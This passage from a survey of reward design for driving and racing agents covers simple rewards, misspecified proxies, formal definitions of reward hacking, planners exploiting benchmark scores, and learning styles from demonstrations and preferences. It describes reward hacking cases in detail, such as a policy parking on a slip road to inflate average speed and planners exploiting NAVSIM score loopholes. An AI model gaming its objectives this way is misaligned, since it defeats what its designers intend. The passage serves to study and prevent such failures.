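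They don't explain the drop for the other planners. Part of it may be that the goals come from recordings of human drivers, and a car stuck behind someone doing 10 m/s has less chance of reaching its goal before the scene ends. Whatever the causes, timidity is not a safe default on a shared road, because a car that stops where people expect it to go can leave the drivers behind it stuck or cause them to run into it.

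### The case for simple rewards

Jaeger and colleagues argued in *CaRL* (2025) that simple rewards are enough if the scale of training is large enough. Their reward is mainly progress along the route, and infractions reduce it or end the episode. A reward with few terms has few weights to get wrong, which is appealing given the trial and error that went into Sophy.

PPO in the table above is a fair test of the idea, though not of CaRL itself. Its reward covers only arriving, colliding and leaving the road, and Distelzweig and colleagues say it needed almost no tuning. Excluding the hybrid, which uses PPO, PPO had the highest score in the interactive scenes with every kind of traffic except recorded human drivers, where SMART scored slightly higher. Much of PPO's advantage came from assertiveness. When the rule-based model drove the other cars, one PPO policy reached its goal in 80% of scenes,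 compared with 25% for PDM.

Such a reward leaves out most of what a passenger would call style. On nuPlan's standard test, PPO and PDM both made adequate progress in 99% of drives. But PPO scored 39 for comfort against PDM's 95, and 63 against 94 for keeping a safe time to collision. A reward that counts only actual crashes does not penalize near misses.

The same test counts somewhat against CaRL. PDM clearly outscores CaRL on it, even though PDM does little more than follow its lane and check for collisions. Distelzweig and colleagues take PDM's score as a sign that the test is too easy to measure how a planner deals with other drivers. Scores on it therefore can't show whether simple rewards are enough for that.

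More training did not solve the problem of unfamiliar traffic. During 100 billion steps of training, the PPO policy hardly ever caused a collision among copies of itself, but its collision rate among rule-based drivers stayed about ten times as high and didn't steadily improve. A more complex reward, with terms for comfort and lane position, did no better, and the gap was even wider. Like the experiments with Sophy's opponents, this suggests that some faults in driving style come from the training traffic, and that rewriting the reward alone won't fix them.

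The hybrid keeps the reward simple and handles style while the car is driving. PDM controls the car whenever it can find an acceptable path. When it can't, the hybrid takes the eight actions that PPO ranks highest, simulates each for one second, and scores the results for safety, comfort and lane position. In rule-based traffic, this raised the comfort score from 28 to 46. That is still poor, but a designer can change how the actions are scored without retraining anything.

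### Styles and their labels

A control may change how a car drives without matching what people mean by its label. Stewards and test drivers judged Sophy and rejected the policies whose reward modelled blame most accurately. Neither Capobianco and colleagues nor Distelzweig and colleagues report asking anyone whether the adjustable cars seemed aggressive or cautious. Their labels can be checked only against measurements, some of which do not clearly fit them.

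BehaviorBench's cautious car has the highest comfort weight of the three, but it had markedly more comfort violations than the normal car. Its low speed limit kept making it slow down, and its eight-second minimum made it adjust its speed constantly. Someone who asked for a cautious driver would probably expect a smooth ride. In one scene, a cautious car waiting at a junction reversed to make room for an aggressive car turning across its path, which a driving instructor would probably not consider cautious.

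With the bold settings, the problem is collisions. Capobianco and colleagues' small margins increased both overtaking and collisions, and the aggressive car in BehaviorBench had the highest collision rate of the three. These results fit the word "aggressive" but not "assertive", which many people would use for a driver who takes a reasonable gap promptly and doesn't hit anyone. A designer might find such a driver by adjusting several weights separately, but neither study reports looking for one.

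A style control can also meet its definition without producing the intended behaviour. In the game Horizon Forbidden West, Capobianco and colleagues trained a policy with one set of styles that rewarded removing parts from enemy machines. The policy learned to use explosives, which often took off several parts at once. This strategy, which the researchers call crude, worked because the reward counted destroyed parts as removed. Distance margins could have a similar weakness in driving, since a car might stay a metre away from other road users and still cut in front of them.

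Distelzweig and colleagues also compared their three cars with the human drivers in the recordings. In the interactive scenes, the aggressive car stayed closest to the human driver's position at the same moment, at an average distance of 5.4 metres, compared with 6.0 metres for the normal car and 14.1 metres for the cautious car. The researchers attribute this result to the aggressive car's higher target speed. The measure depends heavily on speed and is of little use for judging gaps or courtesy.

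## What optimisation does to a flawed driving reward

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether a slightly wrong reward does only slight harm, and whether more capable policies perform better despite it. They used four simulated settings, one of which was road traffic. For each, they wrote a "true" reward for what they wanted and at least one proxy with a deliberate flaw. They trained policies of increasing capability on the proxies and then scored them on the true reward.

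### A speed reward that parks the car

The traffic experiments ran in Flow, a research tool built on the traffic simulator SUMO. Most of the cars followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which a driver goes as fast as possible but slows down when too close to the car ahead. A learned policy set the acceleration of the remaining few. Its only inputs were the positions and speeds of those cars and of the cars directly in front of and behind them. The experiments used two roads, a highway that cars join from a slip road and a highway that narrows from four lanes to two and then to one.

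The true reward favours short commutes and little acceleration. The four traffic proxies cover the three kinds of fault in Pan and colleagues' classification:

| Flaw in the proxy | Kind of fault | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration penalised too lightly | Misweighting | No |
| Lane changes penalised too lightly | Misweighting | Yes, abruptly |
| Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes, abruptly |
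| Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, abruptly |

Capability here mainly means the size of the neural network, which the researchers varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. As a check, they also let a traffic policy choose its acceleration in finer steps, and the proxy reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell.

With average speed as the proxy reward, small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there, because this can produce a higher average speed. Suppose nine cars are on the highway and a tenth is waiting to join. If the tenth car stays stopped, the other nine drive at 30 m/s and the average across all ten is 27 m/s. If it merges, all ten drive at 25 m/s.

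- If the tenth car merges, the average speed is 25 m/s.
- If it parks, the average speed is (9 × 30 + 0) ÷ 10 = 27 m/s.

Parking therefore earns more reward, but it lengthens the average trip. On a 3 km route, every trip takes 120 seconds if the tenth car merges. If it parks, the other nine drivers take 100 seconds, but the tenth is still on the slip road when the simulation ends, say after ten minutes, so the average trip is at least 150 seconds.

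Average speed and commuting time diverge because a car's speed can't fall below zero, so a stopped car lowers the average by the same amount however long it waits, while its commuting time keeps growing. Heavier traffic favours parking. With nine cars on the highway, parking earns a higher reward than merging if the merge would slow everyone by more than 3 m/s. With 29 cars, that threshold falls to 1 m/s. A passenger in the parked car would call it far too timid, even though the reward was for speed.

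Pan and colleagues call such abrupt changes phase transitions, and found four among their nine proxies. The true reward fell with larger networks for only one of the four misweighted proxies, but for four of the five that measured the wrong thing or too little of it. Nine hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a designer should worry more about the choice of terms than about small errors in the weights.

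The researchers also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward, by comparing each policy's actions with those of a small policy that people had checked. For the average-speed proxy, the best of three such detectors rated a bad policy as more suspicious than a good one 71% of the time. The other two did so 53% and 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

### When a proxy is hackable

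Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a formal definition. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's average return under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In other words, moving from π to π′ improves the first score and worsens the second. Let J₁ be average speed and J₂ the negative of the average commute, so that higher is better for both. Merging gives J₁ = 25 and J₂ = −120, while parking gives J₁ = 27 and J₂ = −150, so average speed is a hackable proxy for short commutes.

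A milder omission can be safe if each policy does the same thing on every drive. Suppose the true reward gives 3 for arriving, 1 for a smooth ride and 1 for keeping a proper distance, and the proxy gives 3 for arriving and nothing else. The pair is then unhackable, because any car that arrives has a true reward of at least 3 and any car that doesn't has at most 2. Skalse and colleagues use a cleaning robot to make the same point, that leaving out details is harmless as long as the omitted details together matter less than any one thing that remains.

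The safety disappears once policies can vary from drive to drive. A car that arrives on 90% of drives and always drives smoothly with good spacing has a proxy return of 2.7 and a true return of 4.7. A rough tailgater that arrives on 95% of drives has a return of 2.85 on both, so the proxy ranks it higher even though its true return is lower. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when policies may randomise freely, a pair of rewards is hackable unless both rank all policies identically or one of them rates every policy the same.

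Almost every driving reward fails this standard, so it is less useful for choosing between them. A reward fails if a bad step exists, even if training would never take it, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definitions conservative. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a less strict test. It starts with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward when that policy drives. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the base policy.

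In the same merging simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues found that average speed and commuting time agreed well as long as the learned cars drove like people. Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation for this proxy, but they measured it on drives by policies in training. The two results are compatible because people rarely park on a slip road, so the correlation among human drivers does not show what happens when a car parks there.

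### Planners trained on benchmark scores

Driving researchers now run a version of this experiment whenever they train a planner on a benchmark score. In NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives, a planner proposes a path for the next four seconds. A simulated controller follows the path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The original score is

no at-fault collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12.

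Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, looked for driving faults that this formula misses. The formula gives no weight to driving in the right direction. They built 42 matched pairs of paths in which one path went the wrong way for an average of 8.8 metres, and the scores within each pair differed by an average of 0.00002.

A gap like that matters only if training moves into it. Two planners that first imitated human drivers and then trained on the score went different ways:

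| Measure | ReCogDrive, imitation | ReCogDrive, after reinforcement | NoRD, imitation | NoRD, after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM score | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.738 | 0.846 |
| Correct direction | 0.980 | 0.967 | 0.946 | 0.963 |
| Lane keeping | 0.860 | 0.802 | 0.813 | 0.827 |
| Wobble in planned heading (radians) | 0.50 | 1.69 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

ReCogDrive's score rose, but its lane keeping got worse and its planned path wobbled more than three times as much. NoRD improved on all four measures. Zhu and colleagues point out that NoRD started from a lower score and had more room to improve. NoRD also chooses from a fixed set of paths taken from human driving, which may have kept it from choosing odd ones.

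The formula includes a comfort test, but the planners failed it in only 0.14% of cases. The test has a simple pass mark, and the simulated controller smooths out much of the jerkiness in a plan before the test is applied.

Zhu and colleagues then removed the controller, so that the car moved exactly as planned, and let the planner revise its path every half second. With the controller, reinforcement learning had raised ReCogDrive's score on 288 difficult scenes from 0.580 to 0.798. Without the controller, the same training lowered the score from 0.688 to 0.452. For another planner, Qwen-Drive, training cut the scenes in which the car left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but raised them from 26 to 111 without it. In an earlier set of runs without the controller, 83% of Qwen-Drive's plans had the car slowing down soon. But each new plan set a speed about 2 m/s higher than the previous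 plan had predicted for the same moment, which kept delaying the braking.

A similar fault can cause crashes. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, adapted a planner to a new vehicle using 13.2 km of recorded downtown driving, then trained it on an extended version of the NAVSIM score. The score rose from 0.784 to 0.809. But when the planner drove in a simulator, its at-fault collisions rose from 7.8% of test events to 12.2%. There were only 90 events, so the increase was about four collisions.

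The mechanism is clearer than the size of the effect. The planner began each plan about 0.7 m/s faster than the car was going. This barely affects the score. Making the first part of a human driver's path 1 m/s faster changed it by less than 0.001. But the car executes only the first half second or so of each plan before making a new one, so it speeds up again and again. Training on the score did not correct this. Such training does not always cause harm, though. When the researchers repeated the work on NAVSIM's own data, it reduced collisions from 4.4% to 3.1%.

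Scores based on human judgment have loopholes too. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in the benchmark it uses, which compares a planned path with up to three paths that people have rated. The benchmark checks the path only at three and five seconds, so the car could wander in between, and it counts only the best match, so a planner could aim for whichever rated path is easiest to copy. The paper's training reward therefore checks every second and takes all the rated paths into account. *DriveReward* (2026) trains planners on a learned model's prediction of the NAVSIM score instead of the score itself. Even a perfect prediction of the original score would give no weight to driving in the right direction.

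### Stalling and rushing

Some faulty rewards make cars too timid. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) found that cars trained on Roach, a popular reward for the CARLA simulator, sometimes waited at green lights. Roach rewards a car at every step for matching an ideal speed, which is zero at a red light. If a light is red for 50 seconds and green for 5, a car that never moves collects 50 of every 55 points for speed with little risk of a crash. Many of the trained policies eventually stopped waiting at green lights but still approached them slowly.

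With the same reward, the driving score fell from 34 to 2 when Jaeger and colleagues used four times as much driving experience for each policy update. The score fell because training got stuck on policies that stayed still on many routes, which earned high rewards for position and direction. These policies missed much of the available reward, unlike Pan and colleagues' larger networks, which earned more of the proxy reward in the case of the parked car on the slip road. Under Jaeger and colleagues' own progress-based reward, waiting earns nothing, and the larger batches raised the driving score from 21 to 38.

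Benchmarks can also differ in how heavily they penalise caution. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) describes a planner called SafeDrive that scores 99.5 out of 100 on NAVSIM for avoiding at-fault collisions but 84.3 for progress, while a rival scores 88.6 for progress. Bench2Drive, a benchmark in which the planner drives whole routes, multiplies the score by 0.7 each time a car is too slow and by 0.7 again if it runs out of time, so a drive with one of each penalty keeps 49% of its score. A planner in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) scored 72.0 overall when its reward covered only safety. Adding progress to the reward raised the overall score to 82.4 and lowered the collision-avoidance score only from 98.6 to 98.4.

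*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026) reports a less favourable trade-off. In its closed-loop tests, safety improved, but progress fell from 54% to 48% and close encounters of all kinds, including those that weren't the car's fault, became slightly more common. More hesitation could explain this, since other drivers come close to a car that hesitates, but the results don't establish the cause.

Rewards that favour progress fail in the other direction. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a large reward for speed produced cars that only accelerated and soon crashed. After the researchers cut that reward, the cars lasted longer but developed a new fault. They changed lanes constantly, so the researchers added a reward for staying in the right-hand lane.

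One penalty can cause both problems. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to teach a car to stop correctly, for example at red lights. The car stopped too early with one set of thresholds, but when the thresholds were lowered, it avoided the penalty altogether and learned to break the rules. There may have been a good setting in between, but the designers didn't find it and changed the reward.

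### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposes that a program should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. The program considers many possible true rewards and updates its belief in each by Bayes' rule:

P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward).

The middle term is large when the written reward, in the environment where the designer developed it, leads to behaviour that scores highly under the candidate true reward.

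Suppose the designer wrote the average-speed reward for light traffic, where a merging car slows nobody. Merging there gives both the highest average speed and the shortest commutes, so the designer could have wanted either. In heavy traffic the two aims conflict, because parking instead of merging raises the average speed by 2 m/s but adds at least 30 seconds to the average trip. A program that is unsure which aim the designer had and tries to avoid the worse mistake will probably merge.

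As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states, the method assumes that the written reward works roughly as intended in the training environment. If the designer trained in heavy traffic and didn't notice the parked car, the program would infer that the designer wanted it parked. The designer also has to supply a range of candidate rewards that includes something close to the right one.

According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), uncertainty about the reward also makes the program avoid risk in unfamiliar situations. For a car turning left, avoiding risk usually means waiting, so a method meant to prevent reward hacking could make the car timid on roads that are new to it. The survey also describes programs that ask people about uncertain cases, which would help during development but would be of little use at a junction.

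### Staying close to human driving

A simpler remedy is to penalise a policy for straying from human driving. Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

proxy return − λ × √χ²,

where χ² measures how far the policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the base policy's, and rises steeply when the car reaches situations that are rare for the base policy. In the merging simulation, the true returns, in thousands, were:

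| Training | True return |
|---|---|
| Human-like base policy | −2.28 |
| Average speed, no penalty | −57.38 |
| Average speed, with the penalty | −1.15 |
| True reward | −0.93 |

With the penalty, optimising a previously disastrous reward achieved more than four fifths of the possible improvement over the base policy. But these results are for the best of several values of λ. The theory sets λ from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which a designer who can't write down the true reward has to estimate. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well the policy will perform relative to the base policy, but they don't guarantee that it will be better.

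Choosing a base policy also means choosing a driving style. If the base policy imitates average drivers, a penalty for departing from it pulls the car toward average gaps and following distances, including any tailgating. A designer who wants a gentler car needs either recordings of gentle drivers or a weaker penalty, which leaves more room for reward hacking.

In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu and colleagues tried a narrower version. They scored the drive that results from repeatedly following and revising the plan, and added a bonus for keeping changes in speed within the range that human drivers use. At-fault collisions fell from 12.2% of events under the original score to 1.9%. Most of that improvement came from scoring the resulting drive, which alone reduced collisions to 2.6%.

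### Testing in unfamiliar traffic

With either remedy, a car still needs to be tested in conditions its training didn't cover. Distelzweig and colleagues point out that most benchmarks fill the road with one predictable, cooperative, rule-based driver model, and that researchers often train against the same model. The overall score of their simple-reward policy, like its collision rate, was worse in unfamiliar traffic, falling from 59 among copies of itself to 45 among rule-based drivers and 37 among recorded human drivers.

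Such tests can expose a fault, but they don't identify the reward that would fix it. They also lose some of their value if designers keep changing a reward until the car passes a fixed set of them, because the tests then become part of what the car is optimised for.

A test can also measure the wrong thing. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) describes simulated drivers with adjustable styles. In an early version, most of the drivers stalled, which maximised the speed measure and made the speed control appear to work very well. The researchers noticed because they also checked whether the cars were still moving.

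### Lessons for alignment

Alignment research asks how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, and several of these papers use traffic as a small example. Pan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is likely to get worse as systems become more capable, unless designers take countermeasures. They add that past trends may give no warning, because a policy just below the threshold for reward hacking merges normally.

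Skalse and colleagues see a tension between rewards for narrow tasks and human values, since a policy has no reason to respect anything the designer leaves out of a narrow reward. The policies trained on the map of Tartu, for example, get no reward for respecting stop lines. Sisask and colleagues tested them on routes in the CARLA simulator and watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. The cars had learned to stop for traffic because collisions lowered their reward, but the signs had no effect on that reward. The omission was partly deliberate, because the training map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu.

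Designers cannot always add the missing term, because social norms are often too imprecise to write down. Sony's team found this when more accurate formulas for blame made their racing agent too aggressive.

The traffic experiments support the claim that better optimisation of a flawed reward can produce worse results, because this happened in Pan and colleagues' simulator. They are a poor guide to how often it happens on real roads, because the researchers chose the flaws. The simulated human drivers also follow a formula, and never honk, swerve or wave the merging car in. The true reward is itself a formula, and it omits how a driver feels when a car blocks the slip road.

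Simulated traffic is another source of error. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theory of reward hacking to faulty world models, in which one policy looks better than another but is actually worse. It proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. So even with the right reward, a car could learn to push into gaps because the simulated drivers always brake in time.

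## Learning a style from demonstrations and preferences

Most people can't write down how boldly they drive, but they can demonstrate it, and they can usually tell which of two drives was more aggressive. Researchers have tried to learn rewards from both demonstrations and comparisons. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving as its example of a task whose reward is hard to write. A driver has to balance following distance, speed, pedestrians, the kerb, avoiding frequent lane changes, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they didn't believe they could confidently specify a reward for driving well. They suggested that the true reward might be "personal happiness", which a learning algorithm can't use.

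### Matching a driver's averages

Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver is trying to maximise a weighted sum of features, such as whether the car is in the middle lane or has just hit something, where the features are known but the weights are not. Their method compares drivers by how much of each feature they collect on average. Two drivers with the same averages earn the same average return, whatever the weights are. A car that matches a person's averages therefore drives as well as that person, judged by the person's own weights, even if nobody learns what those weights are.

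The algorithm works like this:

1. Start with any policy and record its averages.
2. Find the weights under which the human outscores every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. Train a new policy on those weights and record its averages.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no weights separate the human from all the policies by more than a small margin.

Suppose the human spends 80% of the time in the right-hand lane and 10% within two seconds of the car ahead, while the starting policy spends 20% and 50%. The weights that best separate them are proportional to the differences, +0.6 for keeping right and −0.4 for following closely. A policy trained on that reward might overshoot, keeping right 100% of the time and never following closely, because the reward keeps increasing after the policy matches the human's percentages.

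Abbeel and Ng finish either by having the designer look through the policies and pick an acceptable one, or by having the program mix them. Using the new policy on 76% of drives and the old one on 24% gives averages of 81% and 12%, very close to the human's. But the program picks a policy once, at the start of each drive, so on about one drive in four the car tailgates half the time. Like the car that tosses a coin between reckless and timid driving, it has the right averages but doesn't reproduce the human's style.

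On a simulated highway, Abbeel and Ng demonstrated several styles, including a "nice" driver who avoided other cars and a "nasty" one who hit as many as possible. The features were the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. Their algorithm found policies that copied each style.

Abbeel and Ng stress that their method did not necessarily find the demonstrator's reward. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* treats the learned "reward" as a classifier that distinguishes the human from the policies found so far, with each new policy optimized to be classified as the human. On this reading, the weights partly describe what the earlier policies got wrong. If the starting policy in the example had kept right 90% of the time, the first weight on keeping right would have been negative, even with the same driver. There is also the general problem that many rewards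 fit the same driving.

### Preferred distances

A skilled driver may take every bend perfectly and still choose a poor route. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, therefore assume only that small changes to a recorded drive would have made it worse. In their model, the probability of a sequence of actions is proportional to e raised to its total reward. The algorithm searches for a reward under which the recorded drive is close to a local maximum and small changes sharply lower the total. It doesn't need to compute the best possible drive, so it is fast enough to handle continuous steering and acceleration.

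Consider a driver whose only choice is how far to stay behind the car ahead, with the reward

−w × (distance − preferred distance)².

The preferred distance that fits best is the driver's average distance, and the best-fitting weight is

w = 1 ÷ (2 × average squared deviation from it).

A driver who typically strays 1 metre from an average distance of 12 metres gets a weight of 0.5, while one who strays 2 metres gets 0.125. The steadier driver therefore appears to care four times as much about distance. The other driver may care less, or may care just as much but be worse at judging it.

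Levine and Koltun tested the method on sixteen 13-second examples of aggressive, evasive and tailgating drivers. The features were speed, distance from the lane centre, and areas in front of, behind and beside other cars. The reward learned for the aggressive driver was high in front of other cars, where a car ends up after cutting in. The tailgater's was high just behind other cars, and the evasive driver's was low all around them. The learned rewards could distinguish these styles largely because the features separated the areas around other cars. If the only feature had been distance to the nearest car, cutting in and tailgating would have looked much the same.

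In *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), Markus Kuderer, Shilpa Gulati and Wolfram Burgard applied inverse reinforcement learning to individual drivers. According to Ilievski, they claimed that passengers will be comfortable only if a car drives much as they do, though studies of passengers would need to test this. Their method described a smooth, continuous path using features such as acceleration, jerk, speed and distance from other vehicles, and learned a set of weights for each driver. As in the two earlier projects, people still chose the features, so learning could correct a badly weighted term but could not add a missing one.

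### Choosing between two drives

To demonstrate a style, someone has to be able to drive that way, and be willing to. A pairwise preference asks only for a judgment about which of two recorded drives is better, or closer to a wanted style. The usual way to turn such judgments into a reward is the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If drives 1 and 2 have returns G₁ and G₂, the probability that a person prefers drive 1 is

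P = e^G₁ ÷ (e^G₁ + e^G₂).

Equal returns give a probability of one half, and a lead of 1.5 gives 82%.

Suppose the reward is w₁ × overtakes − w₂ × collisions. Drive A has three overtakes and two collisions, and drive B has one overtake and no collisions. With both weights at 0.5, each drive has a return of 0.5, so the preference model gives each a 50% probability of being preferred. An expert says that A is more aggressive, so A is the preferred drive if the designer wants an aggressive car. Raising w₁ to 1 and lowering w₂ to 0.25 gives A a return of 2.5 and B a return of 1, which raises the predicted probability that A is preferred to 82%. If the designer wants a timid car, B is the preferred drive. Setting w₁ to 0.25 and w₂ to 1 gives A a return of −1.25 and B a return of 0.25, and the predicted probability that B is preferred is 82%.

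Training adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log P over all the judgments, where P is the probability the model assigns to the answer the person chose. In the example, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20.

If experts always prefer the more aggressive drive, their labels don't indicate how much aggression is enough, so the learned reward will favour a car that is pushier than any they have seen. Someone who wants a moderately assertive car has to ask the experts which drive is closer to that style. The reward also needs a term that can be highest at a moderate value, such as closeness to a target distance, because a positive weight on overtakes rewards every additional one.

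### A score for hand-tuned weights

Preferences can also help people who tune weights by hand. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Calarina Muslimani and colleagues at Sony AI use a number that measures how often a reward and a person agree about which of two drives is better:

(P − Q) ÷ √((P + Q + X) × (P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the reward and the person agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X counts pairs that only the reward rates as equal, and Y counts pairs that only the person rates as equal. Without ties, the formula becomes (P − Q) ÷ (P + Q). A reward that agrees with the person on 80 pairs out of 100 scores 0.6, one that agrees on half scores 0, and one that always disagrees scores −1. Calculating the score takes almost no time, unlike training a policy, so a designer can immediately see how each change of weight affects it.

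The researchers tested it on Lunar Lander, a simple simulation in which a program has to land a spacecraft between two flags. One of the researchers compared 148 pairs of video clips. Eleven practitioners, all with a master's degree or a doctorate, each saw 15 of the pairs and tuned eight weights to match that researcher's preferences. All eleven saw the return of each clip, and six also saw the coefficient.

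The researchers then trained landers on each person's final reward. On average, landers from the group with the coefficient reached the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% for the others, and that group reported a workload about 30% lower. But most people's landers succeeded either almost always or never. Without the coefficient, four people designed rewards whose landers never reached the pad, and the fifth person's lander reached it 99% of the time. With the coefficient, three people's landers reached the pad at least 99% of the time, and the other three had success rates of 60%, 17% and 0%. The difference in success between the groups is statistically significant (p = 0.04), but one or two people's results could have changed it a lot.

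The coefficient also predicts training results imperfectly. One participant's reward scored 0.68 but produced no successful landings, while another's scored 0.62 and every landing succeeded. The participant with the 17% success rate scored 0.73 by rewarding a safe landing and setting the other seven weights to zero. Such a reward ranks finished attempts quite well, but it gives an untrained agent that always crashes almost nothing to learn from.

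Muslimani and colleagues assumed that the eight features were enough to express what the expert wanted. Even so, participants changed the weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it, so the researchers then had a program find the weights.

### A loss that ignores what it can't fit

A program can't easily maximise the coefficient itself, because a small change in the weights usually doesn't change the order of any pair. Muslimani and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth curve and called the result Soft-TAC:

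loss = 1 − average of y × tanh(G₁ − G₂).

Here y is 1 if the person preferred drive 1 and −1 if they preferred drive 2. Tanh rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. When a pair of drives falls near either end, changing the weights barely changes the loss, so that pair has little influence on training. The table compares how much each loss changes for one pair when the gap between the two returns changes slightly.

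| Lead of the preferred drive | Push under cross-entropy | Push under Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy's gradient is largest on the pairs that the reward gets most badly wrong, while Soft-TAC's is largest on pairs with nearly equal rewards and almost zero on a pair whose rewards differ by 3 in the wrong direction.

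Muslimani and colleagues compare Soft-TAC with cross-entropy using five items numbered 0 to 4 and a reward equal to w times the item's number. Four labels correctly rank the higher number first, and a fifth wrongly ranks 2 above 4. Under Soft-TAC, the wrong label soon stops mattering and w rises to about 2.3. Under cross-entropy, the wrong label keeps pulling w down, and it balances the correct labels when w is only about 0.5. They also prove that, for an infinitely steep curve, mistaken labels don't change which reward is best, as long as each label is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward agrees with every correct label.

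That last condition is doubtful for driving style. A pair can be impossible to fit either because the expert made a mistake or because the reward lacks the term that explains the expert's choice. Suppose a few drives look timid to an expert because the car gave way when it had priority, and the reward has no term for priority. Soft-TAC will treat those labels much like mistakes. The weights may be better for the remaining drives, but a designer who looks only at the weights won't see the evidence that a term is missing. Pairs that the trained reward still ranks differently from the expert would be worth watching again.

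On Lunar Lander, the learned weights did about as well as the weights people tuned with the coefficient. Their landers reached the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% under cross-entropy, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

### Aggressive and timid racing

Muslimani and colleagues then used preferences to learn driving styles in Gran Turismo 7, the successor to the game in which Sophy beat human champions. They recorded 79 three-lap races at the Circuit de la Sarthe, in which a car with an adjustable style started behind all 19 opponents. Experts ranked small groups of races from most aggressive to most timid, with the same type of car in each group, and the rankings gave 118 pairwise preferences.

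The program learned only two weights, one for overtaking and one for collisions, and left the rest of the reward unchanged. The overtaking term works like Sophy's passing bonus, and the collision term penalises contact in proportion to the square of the difference in speed. The researchers trained new policies with the learned weights, in six separate runs for each method, and tested them in all 552 cars in the game. In the table, place 0 is first and place 19 is last.

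| Reward | Overtaking weight | Collision weight | Collisions | Trips off the track | Overtaking attempts | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 2.7 | near 0 | 24.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 16.6 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 1.4 | 0 | 19.0 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 16.6 |
| Default, picked for aggression | 0.5 | 0.5 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Timid, Soft-TAC | 0 | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 18.2 |
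| Timid, cross-entropy | 0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 17.5 |
| Default, picked for timidity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 17.0 |

The aggressive Soft-TAC car hit opponents about 24 times as often as the timid one and tried to overtake three times as often. These are large differences to get from 118 judgments and two weights. The timid car was significantly more cautious than the default-reward car on every measure, and it finished further back. It was less certain that the timid car was more cautious than the cross-entropy car.

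The car was poor at aggressive racing, though. Its overtaking weight was more than five times the default, yet it made no more overtaking attempts than the default car and finished no higher. It had about six collisions per attempt, compared with a little over two for the default car. The researchers suggest that contact can spin the car and that leaving the track slows it down, which would cancel out anything it gained by crowding its opponents. A collision weight near zero fits the labels, since the more aggressive races generally had more contact. But with that weight, the reward doesn't directly discourage contact, even when it doesn't help the car. A human who drives aggressively to win has a reason to avoid such contact, but ranking races by aggressiveness doesn't capture that reason.

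A companion experiment on speed shows that how a reward ranks laps does little to determine the size of its weights. The program learned the weight on progress along the track from 1,429 pairs of solo laps, which the researchers labelled automatically by lap time. Soft-TAC gave a weight of about 7 and cross-entropy about 0.5. The two rewards ranked the recorded laps almost equally well, with coefficients of 0.97 and 0.965, but cars trained with the Soft-TAC reward lapped Sarthe in 271 seconds on average, compared with 278 for cars trained with the cross-entropy reward. The Soft-TAC reward also produced faster laps when the researchers trained cars with it on a different track.

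### Whose definition of aggressive

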